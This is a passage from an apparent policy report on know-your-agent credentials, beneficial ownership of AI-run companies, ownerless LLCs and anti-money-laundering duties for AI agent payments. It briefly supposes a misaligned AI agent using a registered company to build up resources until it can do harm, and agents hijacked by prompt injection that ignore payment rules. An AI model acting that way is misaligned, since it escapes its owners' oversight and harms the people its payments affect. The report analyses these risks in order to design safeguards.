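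ERC-8004 provides only a persistent identifier. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it so that agents from different organisations could find and assess each other without an existing relationship. It is still a draft, although its registries have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. Anyone can register an agent by creating a token, and the token's number becomes the agent's identifier. The token points to a file in which the owner describes the agent. The file gives the agent's name, which the owner makes up, but needn't name the owner. The standard contains no spending limits and no way to revoke an agent's authority, although Mao and colleagues credit it with both. It doesn't cover payments, and the only revocation it provides for is a reviewer withdrawing feedback.

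For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, more than 170,000 in all. Most were placeholders, and only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file and at least one live service.

The ratings were even less useful, because fabricating or destroying a reputation typically cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, behaved like coordinated fake accounts. An ERC-8004 number may help a payee recognise an agent it has dealt with before, but a bank could not use it to find the customer behind an agent.

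### The 2026 pilots

*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots, both between businesses. In the first, which is live, Visa works with the business payment companies BILL and Billtrust. An AI agent starts the payment of an invoice that the buyer has approved, Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to recognise the agent, and BILL completes the payment.

The other pilot was a proof of concept by Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, and Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. Hyundai Card gave an AI agent a signed mandate to manage the euro balance of its account in Frankfurt. When the agent asked to exchange currency, Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority and compared the request with the mandate. An AI agent on the Kinexys side could then make the trade, pass it to a human or refuse it.

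These pilots suggest that firms can build KYA into real payment workflows. They are weak evidence about its effect on crime, because every agent belonged to a known company dealing with a known counterparty. Daly gives no figures for fraud prevented or legitimate payments wrongly refused. The Kinexys test covered one agent dealing with one other, and the company plans to test one agent dealing with many.

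A third project is at an earlier stage. Gordon (2026) reports in *'Know your agent'* that Ant International, the global payments arm of China's Ant Group, began working with Mastercard and Visa in September. They are working through an industry platform that Singapore's central bank convened, so that card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces can recognise trusted agents from one another's systems.

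### When the credential and the agent come apart

All these schemes check a key, so any software or person that has the key passes. This causes problems when someone copies an AI agent, steals or sells its credentials, or changes its model, or when the agent hires others.

Two copies of the consumer's shopping agent that share a key could each find a $115 pair of shoes at a different shop. Both shops would receive a valid mandate with a $120 ceiling, and the consumer would pay $230. Under AP2, an agent is not supposed to present a mandate again until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt, but a hijacked agent may ignore this. A firm that sees both payments could refuse the second. AP2 allows card networks and token suppliers to do this but doesn't require it. Visa's one-time number doesn't prevent the double purchase, because each copy generates a fresh one.

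*Provable Authority* (2026) cites researchers who added a use-once rule to AP2 to reduce mandate reuse when requests arrive at the same time. The paper itself proposes a central record that sets aside part of the spending limit before approving each payment. This would prevent the purchase of the second pair of shoes, but every payment would depend on one firm's record.

*AI Identity* (2026) points out that thieves can take an agent's credentials without touching the model. Under AP2, a stolen mandate is useless without the agent's key, and a thief who has both can spend only within the mandate's limits and before it expires. A better defence is to keep credentials away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes custodians that hold the credentials, check each request against what the principal granted, and carry out the operation themselves. The Fireblocks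 product for x402 payments applies a similar idea to private keys.

Resale of credentials is harder to prevent than theft because the verified person cooperates. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026) proposes delegation tokens that only the right person's biometric data can unlock. That would hinder a thief, but a person paid to lend out their identity can also supply their face or fingerprint.

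ERC-8004 allows an agent's identity to be sold, because the identity is a transferable token. The buyer gets the agent's number and the feedback recorded against it. The registry clears the agent's payment address after a transfer. The blockchain shows that the token moved to a new address, but not who controls that address. If the seller hands over the wallet's private key instead of transferring the token, the blockchain has no record of the handover.

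An AI agent may also hire other agents, for example to compare suppliers. The usual safeguard is to let each agent pass on only part of its authority. Some signed tokens enforce this cryptographically, so a hired agent cannot widen its permissions. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a model may still choose which permissions to pass on. The payee then has to check the whole chain of delegation back to a person. *AI Identity* found no deployed standard for doing this in April 2026, and AP2 does not cover delegation between agents. *Internet-Draft PAP* (2026) proposes linking each mandate cryptographically to the one before.

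Even a perfect chain would cover only delegated authority. A launderer can end the chain by having one AI agent pay another for a service, because the second agent can spend the fee as its own owner's money and needs no mandate from the first agent's principal.

An agent's key and credential stay the same after a model update. Gong warns that an update can change an agent's risk even when the wallet's limits haven't changed. For instance, an update might make a purchasing agent easier to fool with false invoices, while all its signatures remained valid. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that firms deploying agents should renew the attestation when an agent or its underlying model changes. It also says that cloud platforms should tie credentials to the environment where the agent runs, which would make copied credentials useless elsewhere. Renewal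 could be a heavy burden for firms whose model suppliers update often, and some firms may skip it, though the spending limits would still cap the loss.

### Are the schemes worth having?

Much of the case for KYA depends on limits that hold even when the model fails. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks a model, and treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. The payee and payment firms check the mandate in ordinary code, so a hijacked agent can buy the wrong item but cannot exceed the mandate's limits.

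Limits on an agent do little to stop launderers, because launderers set those limits themselves. A credential is useful here because it makes payments traceable. An investigator who finds a suspicious payment with a bank-backed mandate can ask the issuer for a name instead of tracing coins from wallet to wallet. The name may belong to someone who rented out their identity, but that person is still a lead, and investigators have the same problem with bank accounts.

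An AI agent can avoid being tied to a verified person by presenting no credential. Supporters of KYA reply that payees can turn such an agent away. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let a shop block most automated traffic but admit agents registered with Visa or Mastercard. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes an identity system for AI agents in China that doesn't prohibit agents without a verified principal. The paper similarly argues that the pressure to register these agents grows as more services ask for proof.

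This argument seems right for card agents, which need shops that take cards and banks that approve the charge. It is much less convincing for self-keyed agents. An x402 seller that required credentials would lose customers to one that didn't, and the operator of a self-keyed agent can keep buying from sellers that don't require them. An ownerless agent could buy only from those sellers, because it has no principal to sign a mandate.

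The companies that profit from agent payments are also writing the standards for them. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired the FIDO Alliance's working group on agent authentication at its launch, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the one on payments. According to PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, the donation helps keep Google embedded in the field.

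Open standards can help smaller companies take part. With AP2's user credentials, a shop can accept an agent from a provider it has never dealt with. If agent providers vouch for their own users, every shop must decide which providers to trust, and most would probably pick a few large ones. Visa says that its first specifications apply to its own network and that it wants to align with global standards bodies. For due diligence, though, openness matters less than what a company must check before it vouches for someone, and no anti-money-laundering rule sets minimum checks for KYA credentials.

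Privacy is a more serious objection. Agents using Visa's protocol sign their requests both when browsing and when paying. Whoever checks the signatures could build a record of what a person's agent looked at, including things it never bought. AP2 reduces what each party sees by sending the order details to the shop and the payment details to the payment firms, and by letting the agent reveal only the limits that apply to a purchase. *Internet-Draft PAP* goes further by using identifiers that last for only one session.

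The Chinese design splits the information between two bodies. The public-security ministry's identity service verifies the person and stores their identity with a reference number. The second body stores that number with the agent's key and identifier. A shop learns only that the agent is "bound to a verified principal". This protects the person from shops and from either body acting alone, but a government that controls both can join the records, which is useful to investigators but would worry dissidents. Throwaway identifiers hide too much, because a payee cannot tell that 500 small payments came from the same agent.

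### Legal status

As of early December 2026, no anti-money-laundering law appears to require a KYA credential or to accept one in place of customer due diligence. In a December 2025 opinion article, *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov argued that American anti-money-laundering and sanctions duties "might" require banks to link every AI agent to a verified customer, but US authorities have made no such rule. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* reports that no Chinese legislation requires the system it describes for tying agents to a principal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun work on identity and authorisation for AI agents, though its standards are usually voluntary for private firms. Britain may act first, through the FCA's planned framework.

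Existing law can still use a credential. The E-Sign Act requires that an AI agent's contract be attributable to its principal, and a signed mandate would be good evidence of that. For due diligence, FATF's standards allow a bank to rely on another firm's identity checks if that firm is regulated, but the bank remains responsible for the result. A mandate backed by another bank's credential might qualify. Registering an agent with a card network or on a blockchain would not, because neither step verifies the principal. If the principal is a company, even a bank-backed credential may give only the company's name, so the bank still has to find the people who own it.

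## Finding the human owner behind a company run by an AI agent

When a company opens an account, the bank must establish that the company exists and find its beneficial owner. Only a human can be a beneficial owner. If another company holds the shares, the bank has to trace ownership through that company's shareholders until it reaches people. An AI agent that runs a company is therefore never its beneficial owner, however many decisions it makes. The bank has to name a human, who may have little to do with how the company spends its money.

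### The three-step test

FATF's interpretive note to Recommendation 10 sets the order of the search:

1. *Ownership.* The bank looks for anyone with a controlling share of the company, held directly or through other companies. Countries commonly set the threshold at 25%.
2. *Control by other means.* If nobody reaches the threshold, or the bank doubts that the main shareholder is really in charge, it looks for someone who controls the company in another way. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, gives the example of a shareholder who follows someone else's instructions out of loyalty or fear.
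3. *Senior management.* If both searches fail, the bank identifies the person in the top management post, such as the chief executive.

At the third step, the bank records a name even when it has found no owner. The preamble to the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation states that managers identified this way are not beneficial owners.

Suppose four people and a family trust each hold 20% of a trading company's shares. A custodial agent chooses every trade, supplier and payment. The only director is a local accountant who signs the annual filings for a fee.

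At the first step, nobody reaches the 25% threshold. The bank should still check who controls the trust, because a shareholder who was also its sole trustee would control 40% of the votes. If the trustee is an outside lawyer, the first step identifies no one. The shareholders are entitled to all the profits, and any three of the five could vote to replace the director, but none of them controls the company alone.

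At the second step, the AI agent has the most day-to-day control, but it isn't human, so the bank should ask who can change its instructions. For example, one shareholder may have set the agent up and have the only administrator password. That person can redirect payments, swap the model or switch the agent off, and is probably the person an investigator would most want to identify. The phrase "other means" is broad enough to cover a password, but share registers and company articles don't record who has one. The bank would have to ask, and would find the answer hard to verify.

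A sensible test of ownership is whether a person can use their technical access to the agent for their own purposes without anyone being entitled to stop them. Technical access alone is not enough, because a software supplier may be able to alter the agents of a thousand client companies, and it would be absurd to record the supplier's chief executive as the owner of all of them.

If the bank finds nobody at the second step, it records the accountant. The accountant can close the account or cancel the agent's software key, and the police know where to find them. The bank has followed the test correctly, even though the accountant receives none of the profits and may not know why the agent made a particular payment.

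When criminals hide behind a figurehead director, investigators look for the person giving the director orders. This is harder with an AI agent because the company can operate for months without anyone giving an order, so there may be no emails or phone calls to trace. The best remaining evidence may be the record of who set up the agent and who pays for its server.

### Could a company have no human owner?

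The company in the example has owners, though none of them is in charge. Some legal scholars argue that a company could have no owners. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes how to create such a company as a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business form. An LLC's owners are called members, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets its internal rules.

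A founder creates an LLC, becomes its only member, and has it adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular program decides. The founder then transfers the program, and any machine it needs, to the LLC and resigns. The LLC can still own property, sign contracts and sue, but no human has any say in its internal decisions. The program need not be intelligent. Bayern suggests that a simple program that brokers cloud storage would do, as long as the LLC has a lawyer on retainer so that it doesn't lose lawsuits by failing to appear in court.

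The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not let the company survive the last step. As Bayern reports the argument, New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company without members is not an LLC. Bayern replies that a definition cannot override a statute's working provisions, several of which allow LLCs without members. The model act that many states follow lets lawyers form an LLC before it has a member, so they can keep ready-made companies for future clients. Under the act, an LLC dissolves 90 days after losing its last member, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Virginia's statute sets no default time limit. Even a dissolved LLC continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years.

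Bayern seems right that an LLC can exist for a time without members, but a court might not let one run that way indefinitely. Legislators allowed shelf companies because they expected someone to buy them, and a judge could decide that this reasoning doesn't cover a company that will never have members. Bayern replies that a court would probably face the question only after the company had done a lot of business. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours discover the arrangement eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It is hard to say whom the purchase wronged, or who should get the house if the court undoes the sale.

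Bayern also offers versions in which the LLC still formally has members. Two LLCs can each become the sole member of the other, and the founder then leaves both. Or an LLC can pay 1,000 strangers a nominal sum to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to vote no. A bank applying the three-step test would not find an owner in either version. In the first, tracing the owner of either company leads only to the other company. In the second, each member holds a tenth of one percent. If a program makes all the decisions and there are no officers, the third step fails too.

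Unlike a court, a bank doesn't need to decide whether the company is valid. Under Recommendation 10, a firm that cannot complete due diligence must not open the account and must consider filing a suspicious-activity report. A company that truthfully says it has no owner should therefore be unable to get a bank account anywhere that applies the standard properly, though it could still keep stablecoins in an unhosted wallet.

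LoPucki accepts Bayern's reading of the statutes and finds it alarming, arguing that companies without human controllers would have their greatest advantage in crime because nobody can jail them. A duty to disclose beneficial owners would force such a company either to admit that software controls it or to lie by naming a false owner. LoPucki thinks investigators could often expose the lie, because front men usually confess when the police confront them.

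That only helps if somebody checks, and company registries mostly don't. Delaware requires directors to be human, and its companies' annual reports must generally list at least one. LoPucki filed a 2016 report for a Delaware corporation that had no directors. The online form did not require a name, the state accepted the payment, and in August 2017 its website still showed the company in good standing.

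An ownerless agent would use a company mainly to deal with people. It could rent a server or hire a contractor in the company's name without revealing that no human was involved. But a company has a registered address where a court can send papers, property the court can seize, and a charter the state can cancel. An agent with only a private key has none of these, so in one respect incorporation would make it easier to control.

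### Companies for decentralised organisations

Wyoming and Tennessee already let software take part in running a company. Both states have passed laws that recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), including ones whose governance is "exercised through a consensus algorithm" (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). A DAO is a group that makes decisions through programs on a blockchain, usually by having holders of a crypto token vote.

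These laws settle whether a program can manage a company, but they are less clear on whether a company can exist without members. Dilendorf Law Firm's *Forming & Operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (2021) explains that Wyoming's ordinary LLC law also applies to DAO LLCs. That law derives from the same model act that Bayern and Scherer disagree about, so their dispute applies to DAO LLCs too. A US court ruled in 2023 that the Ooki DAO could be sued even though it was unregistered.

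Registration does little to help a bank find the owners. According to Arbel and colleagues, Wyoming's articles of organisation for an ordinary LLC require only the company's name and details of its registered agent, the person who receives legal papers on its behalf. The DAO's voting records show which addresses hold tokens, but not who controls those addresses. Someone with 60% of the tokens could spread them over six addresses and appear to be six holders with 10% each. A separate test determines whether that person also controls a financial service that the DAO runs.

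### How well ownership rules work for ordinary companies

All of this matters less if criminals can easily get an anonymous company the usual way. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easy it is by posing as customers of corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients. FATF's standards require authorities to be able to trace a company to its beneficial owner, so a provider should ask for proof of the customer's identity.

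*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of two rounds of an experiment. In the first, around 2010 and 2011, the researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and emailed 3,773 company-formation providers in more than 170 jurisdictions. Each consultant wanted a company to limit liability, reduce tax and keep their affairs confidential, and asked about the price and the identity documents required. The researchers randomly varied the customer's apparent nationality and the details in the email, so that some customers looked much riskier than others. They counted a reply as non-compliant if the provider was willing to form the company without any identification.

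Of 7,146 approaches, 4,365 got no response, 747 were refused, and 1,418 led to a request for identity documents. In the remaining 616 cases (8.7% of all approaches and 22% of those that got a reply), the provider didn't ask for identity documents. On average, a customer had to approach about 11 providers to find one that would sell an untraceable company.

Providers in rich countries were worse at identifying customers than those in tax havens. To be offered an anonymous company, a customer had to approach more than 25 providers in offshore financial centres, but only about ten in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies whose members founded FATF. American providers usually ignored the emails, but of the 660 that replied, 274 offered a company with no identification and only 62 asked for any. Providers in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were especially lax. *Anonymous shell companies*,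 by Allred, Findley and colleagues, used data from 1,639 firms and also found OECD firms less compliant than those in developing countries, but the research teams overlap, so the finding is not fully independent.

The second round, in 2020 and 2021, made about 5,400 approaches:

| Outcome, as a share of approaches | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
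| Asked for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for uncertified identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

Governments had tightened their ownership rules considerably between the two rounds, yet the share of providers willing to break them did not fall. The slight rise may mean nothing, because the second search for providers was more thorough, and some firms had closed and others had opened. Findley and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. Both rounds also measured only what providers offered by email, and some providers might have asked for a passport before completing the sale.

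In both rounds, providers treated risky customers much like safe ones, which is perhaps the worst result for anti-money-laundering policy. Under FATF's "risk-based approach", firms are supposed to look harder at customers who seem more likely to be criminals.

The law seems to make some difference. Findley and colleagues compared the first-round results with a dataset of financial secrecy laws and found that providers tended to be more compliant in places with stricter laws. They call the relationship "relatively strong", but written laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance between places. The United States was the main outlier, with providers much less compliant than its laws would suggest.

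LoPucki describes how Sharman had earlier formed a Nevada corporation with a stand-in director and stand-in shareholders, then opened an account for it at one of the five largest US banks. The incorporation provider and the bank each accepted a scan of a driving licence with an out-of-date address. Sharman's name did not appear on the incorporation documents.

These experiments predate today's AI agents, but there is no obvious reason an agent would do worse than the invented consultants. An agent could also write to thousands of providers, when ten would take a person an afternoon, and choose the one that asked the fewest questions. An operator who wanted a company for a self-keyed agent would therefore have little need for Bayern's contracts.

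### What remains of the ownership registers

Governments have responded to anonymous companies mainly by creating ownership registers, databases where companies must declare their beneficial owners. Banks can check what a customer says against these registers, and investigators can search them without alerting the company.

A register is only useful if its entries are true. For years, Britain published its register without checking people's identities, and Findley and colleagues found entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. Britain began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025. This should get rid of invented people, but a real person who has agreed to stand in for the owner will still pass the check.

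FATF has been pushing countries towards registers. In March 2022 it revised Recommendation 24, on companies. Countries must make companies keep information on their own beneficial owners, and must also have a public body hold that information unless they have another mechanism that works as efficiently. FATF revised Recommendation 25, on trusts, in February 2023. Trustees must hold information on everyone involved, including the person who set up the trust and the beneficiaries, with no 25% threshold. If the family trust in the earlier example opened its own account, the bank would have to identify these people, even though it could overlook them when the trust was only a 20% shareholder.

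The EU has kept its registers but restricted who can see them. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened them to the general public, finding that it interfered too much with owners' privacy. Several countries then closed their registers to the public. Authorities kept their access, as did banks carrying out due diligence. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", including journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to write this into national law.

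The United States has gone much further and dropped the requirement for its own companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, was supposed to create a federal register of company owners that investigators could use, as could banks with the customer's consent. Companies had to start reporting on 1 January 2024, according to Weber and Issar (2026) in *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*. In March 2025, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted domestic companies through an interim rule. On 11 August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information Americans had already filed. The final rule took effect three days later.

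Only companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction still have to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, and they don't have to name owners who are Americans, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. An LLC formed in Wyoming or Delaware doesn't have to file a report, whether it has a human owner, two LLCs that own each other, or no members.

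Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* cautions that this is "not necessarily" the end of the Act for domestic companies. Congress hasn't repealed it, so a later administration could write a new rule, though that administration would have to collect the deleted information again.

LoPucki predicted much of this in 2018, when an earlier version of the Act had little chance of passing. LoPucki argued that American states would resist disclosure because they make money selling company charters to people who want privacy. The prediction was too pessimistic about legislation, since Congress did pass the Act, but it looks more accurate about what American companies would actually have to disclose.

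A separate rule, in force since 2018, still requires American banks to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a company customer, plus one person with significant responsibility for managing it. For the company with five equal shareholders, the bank would record only the accountant. It must check that the accountant exists, but it can generally accept the company's word about who the owners are unless it has reason to doubt it. In February 2026, FinCEN relaxed the rule so that banks need not repeat these checks every time an existing customer opens another account. Like the customer identification rule, this one doesn't cover money transmitters, so a crypto exchange may have no equivalent duty when a company opens an account for its custodial agent.

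### A new kind of company for AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a register built for AI agents. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AI agents run. They want it to solve two identity problems. The "thin" problem is tying each action by an AI agent to a human, which is close to what due diligence requires. The "thick" problem is telling AI agents apart, so that courts can impose penalties that change how the agents themselves behave.

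Owners would have to disclose their identities to form an A-corp, and a sale of the company would take effect only once the new owner was on the public record. The owner would give a private key to an AI agent acting as manager, which could then issue limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100 or to read settings without changing them. A national registry would list each A-corp's public key and the limits on its agents' authority, and anyone dealing with an agent could check both within milliseconds.

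The law would treat anything done with the A-corp's key as the A-corp's act, so the other party to a deal would not have to work out which copy of an agent had signed. If the agent caused harm, the victim could sue the A-corp and trace the company to its owners.

Know-your-agent credentials already offer some of this. The main difference is that Arbel and colleagues eventually want to make A-corps compulsory. AI agents that take significant actions in the economy would have to belong to one, and businesses would have to check an agent's credentials before dealing with it, much as banks check customers. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused, and unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system. Arbel and colleagues also suggest a lighter version covering only high-risk fields such as finance.

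The argument for mandatory identity checks is convincing for money laundering. Arbel and colleagues point out that some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with, either because they are involved in the crime or because checking costs money and loses customers. Both groups could opt out of a voluntary scheme.

The proposal's main weakness is that the registry may contain the wrong names. Checking a digital signature takes milliseconds, but confirming that the listed owner is the real one takes as much work as for any other company. A launderer could pay someone to pose as the owner. The experiments by Findley and colleagues suggest that many of the firms that set up companies wouldn't ask many questions.

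It is also unclear how public the owners' names would be. Arbel and colleagues write that A-corps "publicly tie AI actions to known humans", but also that a business need not learn the owner's identity in an ordinary transaction, which they compare to paying by card. The more private version would stand a better chance in Europe after the 2022 ruling.

Owners would normally risk only the money they had put into the A-corp. Someone could therefore give a risky agent a company with almost no assets and lose little if things went wrong. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold owners personally liable when they underfund a company or use it to hide fraud, and should do so readily for A-corps. They are also open to removing the limit on liability if it causes trouble in practice.

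Another objection concerns AI safety. A misaligned AI agent, meaning one with goals its owner doesn't share, could use an A-corp to build up resources legally until it was strong enough to do harm. The paper answers that such an agent would want resources anyway, and that a court can at least see and seize what an A-corp owns. That is a fair point about registered agents, but the most dangerous ones might also keep some money outside the A-corp.

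Enforcement may be harder than the paper suggests. People acting for themselves would face no new checks, so an AI agent could avoid the requirement by passing for a person. A seller that takes x402 payments can't tell from the payment record whether the payer is a person or an agent, so it would have to demand credentials from everyone or risk liability for guessing wrong.

Companies can also choose where to register. LoPucki argues that rules against companies with no human controller would fail until nearly every jurisdiction adopted them, because the companies would move to the least demanding one. Arbel and colleagues agree that A-corps would eventually need international coordination, which they expect to be slow, but think that large economies could start alone and put pressure on the rest. The United States, the largest economy, however, recently stopped requiring its own companies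 to report who owns them.

An A-corp would add clearer limits and a better record to the custodial agent's account, whose owner the exchange should already know. The self-keyed agent would gain much more from registering, but its operator has stayed anonymous so far and would need a reason to come forward. The ownerless agent could not register honestly, because it has no human owner to disclose.

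## Which firms must carry out the checks

Ownership registers and signed mandates help investigators trace money only if some firm has to check them. When an agent pays by card, the bank that issued the card has that duty. But a crypto purchase made through x402 may involve the maker of the wallet software, the company that hosts the AI agent and the facilitator that submits the payment to the blockchain, and possibly none of them has a legal duty to find out who is paying.

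### What makes a business a VASP

FATF's standards require countries to regulate VASPs. A VASP is any individual or organisation that, as a business, does at least one of five things for someone else:

1. *Exchanging crypto assets for ordinary money*, in either direction.
2. *Exchanging one crypto asset for another.*
3. *Transferring crypto assets*, which means carrying out a transaction for another person that moves an asset from one address or account to another.
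4. *Safekeeping or administering crypto assets*, or the instruments that give control over them, such as private keys.
5. *Providing financial services for an issuer's sale of a crypto asset*, for example by underwriting it. Creating the asset is not enough.

Banks fall outside the definition because other parts of the standards already cover them.

FATF's *Updated Guidance* (2021) explains how to read these words. "As a business" excludes people who do such things rarely and for no commercial reason. "For someone else" excludes a company that moves coins between its own departments. A firm that performs only part of the service can still be covered, because FATF also counts "active facilitation". But FATF excludes businesses that only supply something in the background, such as internet access, cloud computing, hardware wallets or a service that checks whether signatures are valid. A service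 that helps shops accept crypto is a VASP, but a shop is not a VASP just because it accepts crypto.

FATF defines control as the ability to hold, trade, transfer or spend an asset. A firm can have control even if it needs somebody else's key as well as its own, and even if it acts only on the customer's instructions. Someone who launches a service to exchange or transfer crypto for others takes on the duties of a virtual asset service provider (VASP) at launch, even if the software will run by itself from then on.

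### The American line between users and money transmitters

The United States achieves similar results with different rules. These cover money transmitters, which are businesses that accept money or a substitute for it from one person and transmit it to another person or place. These businesses must register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering program and report suspicious activity.

*Application of FinCEN's Regulations to Persons Administering, Exchanging, or Using Virtual Currencies* (FinCEN, 2013) divides people and firms that deal in virtual currency into users, exchangers and administrators. A user obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services, and has no duties as a money transmitter. An exchanger trades virtual currency for other people as a business. An administrator issues a virtual currency and can redeem it. Exchangers and administrators are generally money transmitters.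 The guidance was still in effect in June 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* (2026).

In May 2019, FinCEN explained that it classifies a wallet provider by who owns the coins, where they are stored, whether the owner deals directly with the blockchain, and whether the provider has "total independent control" over the coins. A provider that keeps customers' coins and moves them on request is a money transmitter, but one that supplies software for an unhosted wallet is not. Some wallets need two keys to sign, one held by the customer and the other by the provider. If the provider only adds its signature to the customer's, it is not a money transmitter, because it cannot move the coins alone.

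The 2019 guidance also covers programs that run on a blockchain. FinCEN compares them to crypto cash machines, whose operators are money transmitters even though a machine does the work. If such a program accepts and transmits value, FinCEN says the duties may fall on its owners or operators, on the program itself, or on both. A duty on the program itself would be awkward to enforce, since a program cannot file a report or pay a fine unless somebody has written it to do so. FATF avoids this problem by holding that software can never be a VASP.

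### The businesses around an AI agent

Neither FATF nor FinCEN wrote these texts with AI agents in mind, so the classifications below are inferences from the general rules.

| Business or person | FATF's definition | US guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that holds an AI agent's keys | VASP | Money transmitter |
| Firm that holds one of two keys needed to sign | Probably a VASP | Usually not a money transmitter |
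| Seller of wallet software that the user runs alone | Not a VASP | Not a money transmitter |
| Platform that only hosts AI agents | Not a VASP | Not a money transmitter |
| Platform whose AI agents trade crypto for customers | Probably a VASP | Depends on whether it takes customers' coins |
| Developer that only supplies the AI model | Not a VASP | Not a money transmitter |
| x402 facilitator that serves other sellers | Probably a VASP | Probably not a money transmitter |
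| Principal who spends their own money | Not a VASP | Not a money transmitter |

The two-key wallet suits AI agents well. A company can give its agent one key and have a wallet provider hold the other and sign only payments within the company's spending limits, so a hijacked agent cannot empty the wallet. FATF says such a provider may have control, "depending on the extent of the influence" it has over the assets, and a firm that can veto every payment has a good deal of influence. But under FinCEN's test the same firm lacks total independent control, so an American provider could offer a safer wallet for agents without having to learn whose agents they are. Many would ask anyway, because their business customers sign contracts and pay invoices.

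Agent platforms are the hardest businesses to classify because the term covers several services. A company that rents out a server on which someone runs OpenClaw is a cloud provider, which FATF's rules don't cover, even though its engineers could probably read a private key stored on the machine. A platform that creates the wallet and keeps the key for the customer is safekeeping crypto assets. A platform that leaves the key with the customer but chooses and sends the trades falls between these two cases. FATF's 2021 guidance lists services that give users algorithm-based trading among those that may be covered.

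According to FATF, a tool that searches several crypto services for the best deal may fall outside the definition of a VASP if it only displays prices, but inside it if it also routes the order. By the same reasoning, an assistant that tells its user where to get the best rate for a swap is giving information, but one that then submits the swap may make its operator a VASP, even if both assistants use the same language model.

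The model's developer usually doesn't have to carry out the checks, because FATF does not treat someone who only creates or sells software as a virtual asset service provider (VASP). It does if the developer uses the software to provide a financial service to others, or directs its development in order to do so. An AI company that sells access to a model does not take on these duties just because a customer's agent uses the model to sign payments. If the company's own assistant came with a crypto wallet that the company managed, the company would have the same duties as any other wallet firm. US federal prosecutors have taken a wider view of developers' responsibility in some crypto cases, including cases against people who never held customers' coins.

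The two sets of rules seem to differ most on the x402 facilitator. It verifies a signature and submits a transaction to the blockchain, and FATF does not count a business as a VASP if it does only one of these as a background service. But a facilitator exists to let sellers accept crypto, and FATF says that a business offering this service is a VASP. FATF's definition probably covers a business that runs a facilitator for other sellers but not a seller that runs one for its own sales.

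In the United States, the case for leaving the facilitator out is stronger. The buyer's signed authorisation moves the coins straight from the buyer's address to the seller's, so the facilitator never accepts any coins to transmit. The 2019 guidance treats companies that process crypto payments for merchants as money transmitters, but it refers to companies that receive the customer's coins and then pay the merchant.

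Even if facilitators were classified as VASPs, they might not have to identify the buyer of data unless a payment looked suspicious. They would have to identify the seller, who is their customer in a continuing relationship. But the buyer may use a facilitator only once, and x402 payments are usually far below FATF's threshold for checks on one-off transactions.

A principal who only spends money is a user under US rules and is not a VASP under FATF's definition. The agent's actions could change that even if the principal decides nothing. Suppose someone tells a self-keyed agent to earn enough to cover its server costs, and the agent finds that other agents will pay a small fee to swap one stablecoin for another. If it does this regularly, it is exchanging crypto assets for others as a business, and the principal may have become an unregistered VASP. The principal's best defence would be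 to limit what the agent may do, since FATF does not accept automation as an excuse.

In most of these examples, whether a firm must carry out the checks depends on whether it has custody. Firms that hold the keys can refuse a payment, freeze a balance and demand a name before opening an account, but firms without them often can't, so they would find it hard to fulfil a duty to identify the payer. FATF's "active facilitation" extends the duty to some firms without custody, which is sensible where the firm could still turn a customer away, as a facilitator can.

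Payments between unhosted wallets may involve no firm that has to carry out checks. In its July update on crypto assets, FATF (2026) calls the lack of anyone responsible for reporting suspicious transfers "a structural gap". Of 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of direct transfers between users, 58 rated it high. But only 31 of 133 jurisdictions said they collect and assess figures on the volume of these transfers, so the ratings are based on limited data.

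### Control over a service that runs as software

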